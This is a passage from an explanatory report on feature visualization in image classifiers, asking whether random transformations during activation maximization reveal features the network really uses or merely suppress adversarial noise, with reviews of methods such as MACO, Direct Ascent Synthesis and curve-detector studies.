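# Does surviving input transformations separate a network's real features from adversarial artifacts?

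## What counts as a real feature, and what as an artifact?

Feature visualization is a way to study what a neural network has learned. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, usually one that classifies photographs, and has a computer construct an image that makes that part respond strongly. Ideally, the image shows what the part detects, such as fur or wheels. Very often, though, the image is unrecognizable fine-grained noise, even though the network responds strongly to it.

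A common remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly and at random while constructing it, so that only patterns that keep their effect under these changes can build up. The images then look far more like recognizable objects. It is unclear whether the surviving patterns are the ones the network relies on when it processes ordinary photographs, or just the ones people find easier to look at. Answering this requires some definitions, because writers on the subject use "real", "robust" and even "feature" in several senses.

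### From a unit to an image

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture has 150,528 of them. Layers of simple arithmetic turn these numbers into other numbers, and finally into one score for each class, such as "school bus" or "ostrich". Training adjusts the network's weights, the constants in that arithmetic, until the right class usually gets the highest score.

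A *unit* here means anything inside the network whose response can be measured for any input. It may be a single neuron, a channel (one neuron repeated at every position in the image) or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons). Directions are included because they can be meaningful too. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the images that most excited a randomly chosen direction had as much in common as those that most excited a single neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, wrote that in their experience random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

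In this report, a *feature* is a property of the input that a network computes, such as how furry the picture is. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) count any function from inputs to real numbers as a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reserves the word for a structure in the network's internal activity that predicts a concept and causally affects how the network behaves with respect to that concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces the confusion over the word to genuine disagreement about the right level for analysing networks.

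Neuroscientists have long tried to find out what individual cells detect. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from one cell in its visual cortex, and found that the cell fired for edges at a certain angle. One can study a unit in a network the same way, by running many photographs through the network and keeping those that excite the unit most. But as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, if the top photograph shows a bird on a branch, nobody can tell whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch. Constructing an image from scratch to excite the unit could resolve this ambiguity, since the image should contain only what raises the response.

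The construction relies on the gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduces through a linear model. In that model, a class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight measures how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a linear model approximates it well, and the weights of that local model are the gradient. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the unit's response would rise if that value alone rose slightly.

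Write a(x) for the unit's response to the image x. The computer starts from random noise, calculates the gradient, changes the image slightly in the direction that the gradient indicates, and repeats:

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here η is a small step size. This is nearly the same procedure as training a network, except that it changes the image instead of the weights. After enough steps the response is high. Nguyen and his co-authors show the outcome for the "bell pepper" unit of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. The network classifies the final image as a bell pepper, but a person sees coloured static. Olah and colleagues call such results "a kind of neural network optical illusion".

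### The same procedure, started from a photograph

An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly, by optimization, to make a network give a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues, who named these inputs, looked for the smallest change r to a photograph x that would make the network assign x + r to a class of their choosing. They succeeded with every image they tried. In one set, the network classified photographs of quite different things all as "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

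Most later work reverses the problem by fixing a limit ε on the size of the change and looking for the most damaging change within that limit. This clearly resembles feature visualization if we take the unit to be the output score of some wrong class.

| | Feature visualization | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | maximize a(x) over images x | maximize a(x₀ + δ) over changes δ |
| Limits | pixel values stay between 0 and 1 | the same, and −ε ≤ δ ≤ ε for every pixel value |
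| Starting point | random noise | a photograph x₀ |
| Each step | follow the gradient | follow the gradient, then cut δ back to the limit |

An attacker who does not care which wrong answer the network gives can maximize its error on the right class and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran the same optimizer from noise and from photographs. Starting from noise, it produced images that still looked like noise but that an ordinary network assigned to a class with more than 90 percent confidence. They also measured the distance from each starting point to the class "truck". Across many networks, the distance from noise correlated closely with the distance from photographs of other things, which was slightly shorter. So the static in a failed feature visualization and the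 invisible change in an adversarial example are probably much the same phenomenon, and findings about one are relevant to the other.

Tiny changes to an image can add up to a large effect. If the gradient has size 0.01 at each of the 150,528 input values, and each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the response rises by about 5.9 when every change has the sign that increases it. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical effect is about 0.015, nearly four hundred times smaller. This calculation holds only where the linear approximation does, and Salvatore and colleagues report that the field has reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. But the gap between random and chosen changes is easy to observe. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network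 still got 51 percent right. Chosen changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Adversarial training is the standard defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

minimize over weights θ the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

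L is the network's error on image x with correct label y. The inner problem is the attack from the table. Throughout training, the computer attacks each training image, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked image correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, their network reached 46 percent accuracy against a strong attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28 percent under attack and 93.6 percent on unaltered pictures, where the best ordinary network reaches 99.5 percent. Adversarial training therefore changes a network considerably and somewhat lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures, but does not make it immune to attack.

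### Three meanings of "real"

Calling a pattern a real feature rather than an artifact can mean that the network uses it on natural inputs, that it predicts labels in natural data, or that people can recognize it. A pattern can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another.

Take an invented unit, the "heron" output of a network that names the birds in photographs. Its response is a sum:

response = N + G + max(0, D − 5) + max(0, S − 5) + max(0, K − 5)

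N measures how much of a long grey neck the picture contains. G measures a grid, too faint to see, that one model of camera leaves on its pictures. Most of the heron pictures in the training set happened to come from that camera, so the network learned to count the grid as evidence of a heron. In bird photographs generally, the camera is no more common with herons than with ducks. D measures the fine grain of pictures taken at dawn. Herons feed at dawn, so the grain does predict herons, but a person sees it only as grain. S measures spiral staircases in colours that no actual staircase has, and K measures one particular arrangement of speckle. In natural photographs D, S and K never get above 1, so the last three terms are always zero. But an optimizer that starts from noise may drive D, S or K to 20.

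| Pattern | Used on natural inputs | Predicts herons | Recognizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey neck (N) | yes | yes | yes |
| Camera grid (G) | yes | no | no |
| Dawn grain (D) | no | yes | no |
| Bright staircase (S) | no | no | yes |
| Speckle (K) | no | no | no |

All five can excite the unit and could turn up in an optimized image. An *adversarial artifact* is an optimized pattern that excites a unit by a route the network does not use on natural inputs. The grain, the staircase and the speckle are all artifacts, even though the grain carries true information about herons and the staircase would look good in a paper. The grid is not an artifact, so a *faithful explanation*, one that correctly describes the computation the network performs on natural inputs, would have to include the grid and leave out the staircase.

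The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, instead defines an artifact as a by-product of the way a system processes its input, as a lens flare is a by-product of a camera's optics. A viewer can infer from a flare where the light is coming from, even though the flare is not an object in the scene. Artifacts in this sense can be predictive, and a network can use them, so a faithful explanation may include them. Buckner also warns against treating human recognition as the test of whether a feature is real. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people. Barez and colleagues likewise allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no words.

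Use is the hardest of the three to establish, because it takes an experiment. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) sets out Freiesleben's two conditions for saying that a part of a model represents a concept: the part becomes active when the concept is present in the input, and manipulating the part changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction. Correlation alone is not enough, because a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept off a network's internal activity, can succeed with a concept that the network never uses (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In a simple experiment on the heron unit, erasing the camera grid from a photograph lowers the response, while erasing the dawn grain has no effect.

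The confusion affects how people judge explanations that have been made to look natural. Ilyas and colleagues hold that ordinary networks rely on patterns that predict the label in natural data but mean nothing to people, and that a small, chosen change to the input can reverse what these patterns predict. If they are right, making an explanation look natural hides part of what the network is doing. Someone who takes "real" to mean "recognizable" will think it removes artifacts.

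### Three things that can be robust

"Robust" has a similar problem, since it can describe a pattern, a network or a method of explanation.

A pattern passes the *transformation test*, and counts as robust, if the unit's average response stays high when the image is randomly shifted, rotated, rescaled or otherwise disturbed. The test applies to one pattern and one unit, and a pattern can pass even if a particular disturbance greatly weakens the response.

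A network has *worst-case robustness* if it keeps giving the right response under every change within a size limit. Good average performance under random changes does not guarantee this. On the handwritten digits, the same kind of network that withstood heavy random noise failed completely against small chosen changes. A pattern can pass the transformation test even if the network is not robust. Olah and colleagues obtained their well-known images from GoogLeNet, a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

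A method of explanation is robust if it gives much the same result when the researcher changes its settings. Feature visualization does poorly by this measure. Nguyen and colleagues compared seven versions of the method on the same output units of the same network. Some scatter fragments of bell pepper across the picture, while another gives natural colours and a more realistic overall structure, and these differences must come from the methods. Olah and colleagues found that merely describing the image in different coordinates during the optimization led to "quite different visualizations", though they add that a fair comparison is difficult. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders, a newer technique that breaks a network's activity down into a large set of learned features, do not arrive at a unique decomposition either.

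The transformation test measures how robust a pattern is, but researchers want to learn whether the network uses that pattern on natural inputs. Robustness may not be good evidence of this, because the test can go wrong in two ways. It might pass the staircase, which is large and bold enough to survive a small rotation, even though no natural photograph excites the unit that way. It might also reject the camera grid, which a slight change of scale could destroy, even though the network responds to it regularly.

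## How does the transformation test work in feature visualization?

Researchers added random transformations to feature visualization to remove the static that appears when an image is optimized to activate a unit. Olah et al.'s *Feature Visualization* reports that the static appears even when the step size is carefully tuned. With enough optimization, some of what the unit really detects tended to appear too, but static still dominated the image.

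### Where the noise comes from

Some of the static comes from the way networks shrink images. A convolution is a small window of weights that slides across the picture and takes a weighted sum at each stop. With a stride of 2, the window moves two pixels at a time, which halves the width of the result. If the window is three pixels wide, neighboring windows overlap by one pixel, so every second pixel along a row lies in two windows and the rest lie in only one.

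The gradient for a pixel adds up the contributions of all the windows that contain it. In two dimensions, some pixels receive four contributions, their immediate neighbours two and their diagonal neighbours one. The result is a checkerboard unrelated to the picture's content. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced the checkerboards in computer-generated images to the same uneven overlap, which occurs whenever the width of the window is not a multiple of the stride. Max pooling, another way to shrink an image, keeps only the largest value in each small block, so only that value receives a nonzero gradient. An optimizer that follows such gradients for thousands of steps adds their pattern to the image.

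Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, found some support for this account in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image-generating network. Units in its early layers gave clear visualizations even with a very simple version of the method, probably because the gradient had few convolutional layers to pass through. But uneven overlap can't fully explain the patterns. A vision transformer cuts the picture into separate square patches, so no windows overlap, yet Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found far more fine detail in images optimized for a vision transformer than in photographs. They saw no such excess with VGG, an older network with several pooling layers. Olah and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why the patterns form.

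### What each remedy costs

Every remedy restricts the image. Olah and colleagues ranked the options by how much they restrict it, from no restriction to selecting real photographs.

| Approach | How it restricts the image | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | any pixel values will do | the result is an adversarial pattern |
| Frequency penalty | penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | real edges fade along with the noise |
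| Transformation test | the image must still excite the unit after small random changes | fine detail can vanish, as the calculation below shows |
| Learned prior | searches only among images that a second, generative network can produce | it is unclear which network a given detail comes from |
| Real photographs | picks the photographs that excite the unit most | things that merely accompany the cause appear with it |

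Weakly restricted optimization can reveal what causes a response, but the resulting images may have little to do with how the network behaves in practice. Strong restrictions produce realistic images, but they make it harder to tell what causes the response from what merely accompanies it.

The commonest frequency penalty is called total variation. The optimizer maximizes

a(x) − λ · R(x)

where R(x) is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a grey picture 224 pixels wide and high, a single vertical edge from black to white costs 224. One-pixel stripes with a contrast of only 0.01, which nobody would notice, cost about 500. So the penalty falls mainly on static, but edges are not free.

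Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that maximizing a(x) − λR(x) is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x)) · exp(−λR(x)). The penalty R(x) therefore acts as an *image prior*, an assumption about what pictures look like that comes from the researcher, not the network. The finished image reflects both the unit's preferences and this prior, so someone who sees smooth shapes in it can't tell which of the two produced them.

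### The test as an average

The transformation test changes the goal of the optimization. Write τ for a random transformation, such as a shift of a few pixels. The computer now looks for the image x that maximizes

the average of a(τ(x)) over random transformations τ

In practice it draws one transformation at each step, applies it to the image, and follows the gradient of the response to the transformed version:

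x ← x + η · ∂a(τ(x))/∂x

Each step uses a new random transformation, so changes to pixel-sized details can cancel out over many steps, while nearly every step pushes a broad shape in the same direction.

For most of their images, Olah and colleagues applied these operations in order at each of 2,560 steps:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
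3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

A person would barely notice most of these changes. In a picture 224 pixels wide, rotating by 5 degrees moves the midpoint of an edge by about 10 pixels, and enlarging by 5 percent moves it by 5.6. Both operations move points near the centre much less, so most of the movement there has to come from the random shifts.

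The average response equals a(x) minus the response that the pattern loses, on average, under transformation. The subtracted term resembles the frequency penalty, except that it depends on the unit. Total variation penalizes an edge by the same amount in every network, whereas a random shift penalizes it only if the shift weakens this unit's response. This dependence on the unit is the best reason to think the test could reveal something about the network, and it is worth checking in a case simple enough to calculate.

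### Stripes and a linear unit

If a unit is linear, its response is a weighted sum of the pixels. Averaging its responses over every possible shift of the image gives the same result as averaging shifted copies of its weights and applying them to the unshifted image. The test in effect replaces the unit with another linear unit whose weights are a blurred copy of the original ones.

Let the weights form vertical stripes that repeat every P pixels, and average over 16 shifts of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 15 pixels. At a period of 2, the weights alternate between +1 and −1. A shift of one pixel turns every +1 into a −1, so eight of the shifts cancel the other eight exactly. In general, the fraction of the stripes' amplitude that remains is

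| sin(16π/P) / (16 · sin(π/P)) |

| Period of the stripes, in pixels | Amplitude that remains |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 8 | 0% |
| 16 | 0% |
| 24 | 41% |
| 32 | 64% |
| 64 | 90% |
| 128 | 97% |

Whether stripes survive these shifts depends only on their width. In the invented heron unit described earlier, the camera grid enters as a linear term. If the grid repeats every 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels, the shifts erase it from the visualization completely, even though it affects the unit's response to every photograph from that camera. Blurring the gradient at each step, an older technique that doesn't involve transformations, would have much the same effect. For a linear unit, then, the transformation test is a frequency filter, and passing it doesn't show whether the unit uses a pattern when it responds to photographs.

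Real units are not linear, which can change the answer entirely. For example, a channel built from small detectors might read a row of n pixels that alternate between +1 and −1. Each detector subtracts the pixel on its right from the pixel on its left, and the channel adds up the results. Most networks also set negative values to zero, a step called rectification.

| Where the detectors sit | Rectified? | Response before the shift | After a one-pixel shift | Average |
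|---|---|---|---|---|
| every second pixel | no | n | −n | 0 |
| every second pixel | yes | n | 0 | n/2 |
| every pixel | yes | n | n | n |

In the last row, the finest possible stripes lose nothing, because some detector is always in the right place to respond to them. Shifts alone can never remove such a pattern. Rotation and scaling work better, partly because they calculate new pixel values by interpolating between the old ones, which blurs the stripes before they reach the network.

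The stripe calculation also assumes a fixed pattern, but with a nonlinear unit, the optimizer can search for patterns that keep their effect under every transformation on the list. Attackers use the same method to make adversarial examples that survive a change of viewpoint.

### Waves instead of pixels

A second technique also affects how the images in *Feature Visualization* look. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a list of pixel values is highly redundant. Olah and his co-authors instead described the image as a sum of waves (a Fourier transform), rescaled so that waves of every width carry equal energy in natural images. They removed the correlations between colours in a similar way.

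In photographs, a wave's amplitude is roughly proportional to its period, so after the rescaling, a step of a given size changes a wave of period 64 about 32 times as much as a wave of period 2. With plain gradient steps the ratio is 32 squared, or 1,024, because the scaling factor also multiplies the gradient. Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that evens out the gradients of different coordinates, so their ratio was probably nearer 32.

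Unlike a penalty, such a change of coordinates, known as preconditioning, leaves the images with the highest response the same. Waves can still describe any image that pixels can, including static. But the response has many local peaks, and the search now takes a different path, which can end on a different peak. Olah and colleagues could not decide whether preconditioning merely speeds up the search or also steers it towards other images. Ordinary optimization kept improving for as long as they ran it, which suggests that it was only slow. But preconditioning seemed to reduce the static even when they switched everything else off.

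Their best images combine waves with random transformations, so we can't tell from looking at them how much each contributes. Most later work also combines methods. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use both waves and random transformations in a single algorithm. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with penalties on total variation and large pixel values. *Hypersolid* (2026), which reconstructs photographs from a network's internal activity, starts with a 28-by-28-pixel image, enlarges it in stages and penalizes total variation.

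Fel and colleagues removed the parts one at a time. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average in real photographs and optimizes only the phases, meaning where the crests fall. This is a much stricter image prior than rescaling. MACO also adds noise and takes random crops, which cover about a quarter of the image on average. They tested both methods on the class scores of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. FID, in the table below, is a standard measure of how far a set of images lies from real photographs, based on another network's activity.

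| Method | FID (lower is closer to photographs) | Response of the class unit |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled waves, with transformations | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Rescaled waves, without | 312.5 | 12.4 |
| MACO, with transformations | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO, without | 324.5 | 11.7 |

Without transformations, MACO's images are no closer to photographs than the looser method's, so the right overall mix of fine and coarse detail is not enough. With transformations both methods improve, and MACO improves much more. The comparison between methods is not quite fair, because the looser method used a different set of ten transformations. The last column shows that transformations reduce the looser method's response by about three quarters and MACO's by more than half. Most of the response that an optimizer can reach therefore depends on patterns that these transformations destroy, but we can't tell from these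 figures how many of those patterns are artifacts and how many are fine detail that the network uses.

Adding more transformations does not make up for a weak prior. Fel and colleagues report that the 2017 recipe fails on modern networks no matter how many transformations are applied. A weak prior is also a problem when the optimization starts from a photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports visible and meaningful changes with rescaled waves and with MACO, but not with plain pixels.

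### Direct Ascent Synthesis

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) obtained far more realistic pictures by combining random transformations with a different image prior. They used CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns any picture or caption into a list of 512 numbers, and the lists for a picture and its caption should point in nearly the same direction. They chose a caption, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", and searched for a picture whose list pointed the same way as the caption's.

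Instead of adjusting pixels, they built the picture from layers of different resolutions:

image = ½ + ½ · tanh( sum over r of P_r, each enlarged to 224 × 224 )

P_r is an r × r pixel image, with r ranging from 1 to 224. Applying tanh to the total keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The optimizer adjusts all the image layers at once.

The smallest layer is a single colour spread over the whole picture, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at all 50,176 pixels. Fine noise cancels in that sum, while broad tendencies add up. But the largest layer can still contain any noise pattern. Like the rescaled waves, the layers make broad patterns easier to reach without ruling out noise, so in this respect they too are a change of coordinates. The finished pictures have about the same balance of coarse and fine detail as photographs.

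The optimization took only 100 steps. At each step, Fort and Whitaker evaluated 32 copies of the picture, each with random noise of standard deviation 0.2 and a random shift in any direction of up to 56 pixels, a quarter of the final picture's width. To leave room for the shifts, they generated a picture of 336 by 336 pixels and kept the middle. They also averaged the gradients from three CLIP models.

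For the linear unit above, shifts this large would leave only 9 percent of the amplitude of stripes with a period of 32. Yet the finished pictures contain plenty of detail finer than these stripes. CLIP must therefore respond to much of this detail wherever it appears, as the channel with a detector at every pixel does.

Fort and Whitaker illustrate what each part contributes with three pictures. Optimizing pixels directly gave the usual adversarial pattern. Adding shifts, noise and the group of three models without the layers produced some structure, but it lacked coherence. The complete method gave a natural-looking image. They write that the transformations and the layers work together and neither is enough alone. The group of models matters less because one model is enough, although some CLIP models produced poor pictures for no obvious reason. Three pictures don't measure how much each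 part contributes, but they are consistent with the FlexiViT figures. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the layers prevent adversarial solutions so well.

### The test or the image prior?

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2021) seem to have obtained recognizable images with transformations alone. In *Towards interpreting computer vision based on transformation invariant optimization*, they optimized an image for one class of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, rotated it by 10 degrees, and optimized it again, repeating this until the image had gone full circle. They used no penalty. The image for "soccer ball" developed the edges of a hexagon, where ordinary optimization had produced static. However, they rotated the image itself in every round, and each rotation normally involves some interpolation, so their procedure may have blurred the image repeatedly. They also inverted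 the colours of the published images to make them easier to see, and the network no longer assigned the inverted images to the intended class.

A more thorough attempt is *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), which is described as needing no explicit regularizer. With the same settings throughout, it produced recognizable images for dozens of networks of very different designs. One of its transformations, ColorShift, multiplies each colour channel by a random factor and subtracts a random amount. In a test on an adversarially trained network without ColorShift, the total variation penalty had to be set just right to avoid both noise and blur. With ColorShift, the strength of the penalty hardly mattered, and the method worked even when the penalty was removed. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that unnatural colours force the optimizer to find meaningful structure, whereas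 an image prior may let an image score highly just by having natural colours and textures. This is good evidence that transformations can do something a prior can't.

But Plug-In Inversion also starts with a small, coarse image at the centre and enlarges it over seven stages of 400 steps each. Ghiasi and colleagues count this among their "augmentations", along with the random shifts. It is effectively an image prior, because it settles the broad structure first and fills in the detail later. It does not test whether a pattern survives a transformation. In their examples, images made without this procedure split the object across the edges.

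Szokalski and Modrzejewski varied the strength of the transformations while visualizing two kinds of units in Stable Diffusion, single channels and features from a sparse autoencoder. They tried four settings, from no transformations to shifts of 16, rotations of 45 degrees and scaling by 1.8. For most of the single channels, the mildest transformations worked best. Without transformations, dense repeating artifacts remained, and stronger transformations washed out the structure. No setting was consistently best for the autoencoder features. In a separate comparison, they started some runs from a picture that the network had generated with the unit turned up and others from random noise, and all the runs that started from noise still produced noise.

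Penalties that involve no transformation matched the test's apparent success on one feature that Szokalski and Modrzejewski studied. With weak restrictions, the feature's image was a muddy texture resembling a crowd. Strong transformations turned it into cables, which also appear in the images that excite the feature most. The same cables appeared when they instead penalized values outside the network's usual range, or kept the mean and variance of the values near normal. The crowd texture was probably a poor local peak, and any of these methods was enough to move the optimizer away from it.

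Other recent methods rely more heavily on real images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activity it causes inside the network has the same distribution as the activity caused by real photographs, rather than maximizing a response. ResNet50 assigned 99.9 percent of the resulting images to the intended class. It did so for only 21.3 percent of images from the 2017 Fourier method, even though the optimizer had been raising that class's score. Görgün and colleagues suggest that the Fourier images contain irrelevant features that mislead the network. VITAL's images resemble photographs, which is expected because the method relies heavily on real ones.

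The clearest evidence that the prior influences the images comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared methods at similar levels of response. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model, which generates realistic images by removing noise step by step, and adjusts each step to strengthen the feature's response. Across 100 features of a vision network called DINOv3, the average response was 16.20 for EnergyDPS and 16.51 for MACO. On a scale from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images shared a meaning, human raters gave EnergyDPS 2.92 and MACO 1.92. Because the responses were nearly equal, the difference in clarity comes from the method, as it did in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior of natural images may miss evidence that the network uses but that does not look natural.

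A recognizable optimized image can also affect a model much more strongly than a natural image does. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimized pictures for a model that predicts human brain activity. Their pictures for an area that responds to faces contained face-like features and raised the predicted activity about four times as much as a photograph of a face did.

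## Do the surviving images show how the network handles natural inputs?

The best evidence that the surviving images show how the network handles natural inputs comes from a few neurons in GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten early-layer neurons whose optimized images show curves, each at a different angle. They used several methods that involve no optimization to test whether these neurons also respond to curves in ordinary pictures.

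### Curve detectors

Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one excited the neuron under study. The images came from ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used to train GoogLeNet. Curves at the neuron's preferred angle produced the strongest responses, and curves that were too flat or slightly rotated produced weaker ones. Curves at a very different angle produced the most negative values, which the network then sets to zero.

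Rotating a photograph that excited one neuron made its response fade while the response of the next neuron rose. Simple drawings of curves also excited the neurons. The best drawings raised the response to 24 standard deviations above its average and had about the same angle and curvature as the optimized image. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then built curve detectors by setting every weight by hand, following the algorithm they had found in GoogLeNet. These artificial neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and angles much as the originals did.

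Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that the optimized image establishes a causal link, since the optimizer added everything in it to make the neuron fire more. That is also true of artifacts, such as the bright staircases that an optimizer adds for the invented heron unit because they raise its response. In *Zoom In*, the optimized image shows that curves can excite the neuron, but the photographs are needed to show that they usually do, so the paper uses both.

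Even for these neurons, the optimized image only partly shows how they respond to natural images. The most closely studied one fires in only 11 percent of cases, and usually weakly. Weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of its responses. Cammarata and his co-authors suspect that the rest comes from labelling errors and from noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Many of the images he had not labelled as curves turned out to contain faint ones. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations, so a neuron can have a clear meaning and still be easy to disturb.

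Curves are also an easy case for the transformation test. These neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, more than twice the largest shift in the 2017 recipe. Ten neurons cover the full circle of angles at intervals of roughly 36 degrees, so rotating a curve by up to 5 degrees usually leaves it within range of the same neuron. A unit that depended on fine texture would be a harder case.

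### Can people predict a unit's response?

Few units have been studied this thoroughly, and researchers often have little more than the images to go on. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much people learn from such images. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that had the opposite effect. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's range, and had to pick the one that excited it, so guessing would be right half the time. In some trials the eighteen images were optimized with the 2017 method, and in others they were photographs.

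Participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with optimized images and 92 percent of the time with photographs. They were also less confident with optimized images and took almost four seconds longer to answer. In a second experiment, people who knew this kind of network did no better than people who didn't. Channels chosen for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than channels chosen at random.

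Photographs may have an unfair advantage here because the test images are photographs too. If the birds that excite a channel usually sit on branches, someone who matches branches will score well without knowing whether the channel detects birds or branches. Borowski and her co-authors reply that people need explanations of how networks treat natural inputs, so natural inputs are the right test. They add that supporters of visualization often present its not relying on natural images as a strength.

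In a second study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) dealt with the bird and the branch more directly. They took photographs that strongly excited a channel and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the area of a picture 224 pixels wide. They made two versions of each photograph, one with the square where it reduced the channel's response most and one with the square where it reduced the response least. Participants had to say which version excited the channel more. Someone who knows that the channel detects birds should choose the version in which the bird is still visible. Optimized images should be especially helpful here, because they are supposed to separate what causes the response from what merely appears alongside the cause.

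| Experiment | With optimized images | With photographs | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| The same task, second experiment | 72% | 91% | – |
| The same task with a single exciting image | 64% | 73% | – |
| Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, covered photographs | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

In the last experiment, the optimized images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible, regardless of the channel, was right 63 percent of the time. The two lead researchers took the test and scored at most six percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so the workers' carelessness doesn't explain the result. The photographs also lost their advantage, which suggests that in the first task they had helped partly by showing the usual surroundings. But a large square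 can hide several things at once, so this is a fairly crude test of what causes a response.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task with nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Photographs helped participants more than optimized images did for every network tested with both. Optimized images helped considerably more for an adversarially trained ResNet50 than for an ordinary one, but still less than photographs.

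They also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. Participants judged photographs from around the 99th percentile of the channel's responses instead of the most extreme ones in the collection. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimized images and also dropped sharply with photographs. Both kinds of image therefore mainly help people recognize the most extreme inputs, and nearly all natural inputs are less extreme than that.

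These experiments show that images made with the full method, including transformations, carry some information about natural inputs, but usually less than a few well-chosen photographs. None of the experiments included images optimized without transformations, so we can't tell how much the transformations contribute.

### Do visualizations and photographs activate a network in the same way?

Poor predictions might be due to the people rather than the images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) made the comparison without human participants. They reasoned that if a visualization of the "cat" output shows what the network detects in cats, it should produce much the same activity inside the network as photographs of cats do.

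The researchers chose ten classes at random and made ten visualizations of each class's output unit in GoogLeNet, using the standard random shifts, rotations and rescaling. Output units suit this purpose because it is clear what they are meant to detect. The researchers then ran the visualizations and photographs through the network and recorded the activity in each layer, leaving out photographs that the network misclassified.

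To compare two inputs at a given layer, they ranked all the values in the layer from lowest to highest for each input and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. This measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They averaged it over three kinds of pair:

- S, two photographs of the same class
- D, two photographs of different classes
- V, a visualization and a photograph of the same class

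The raw numbers are hard to interpret because photographs of any two things have some activity in common. Geirhos and his co-authors therefore rescaled them:

score = (V − D) / (S − D)

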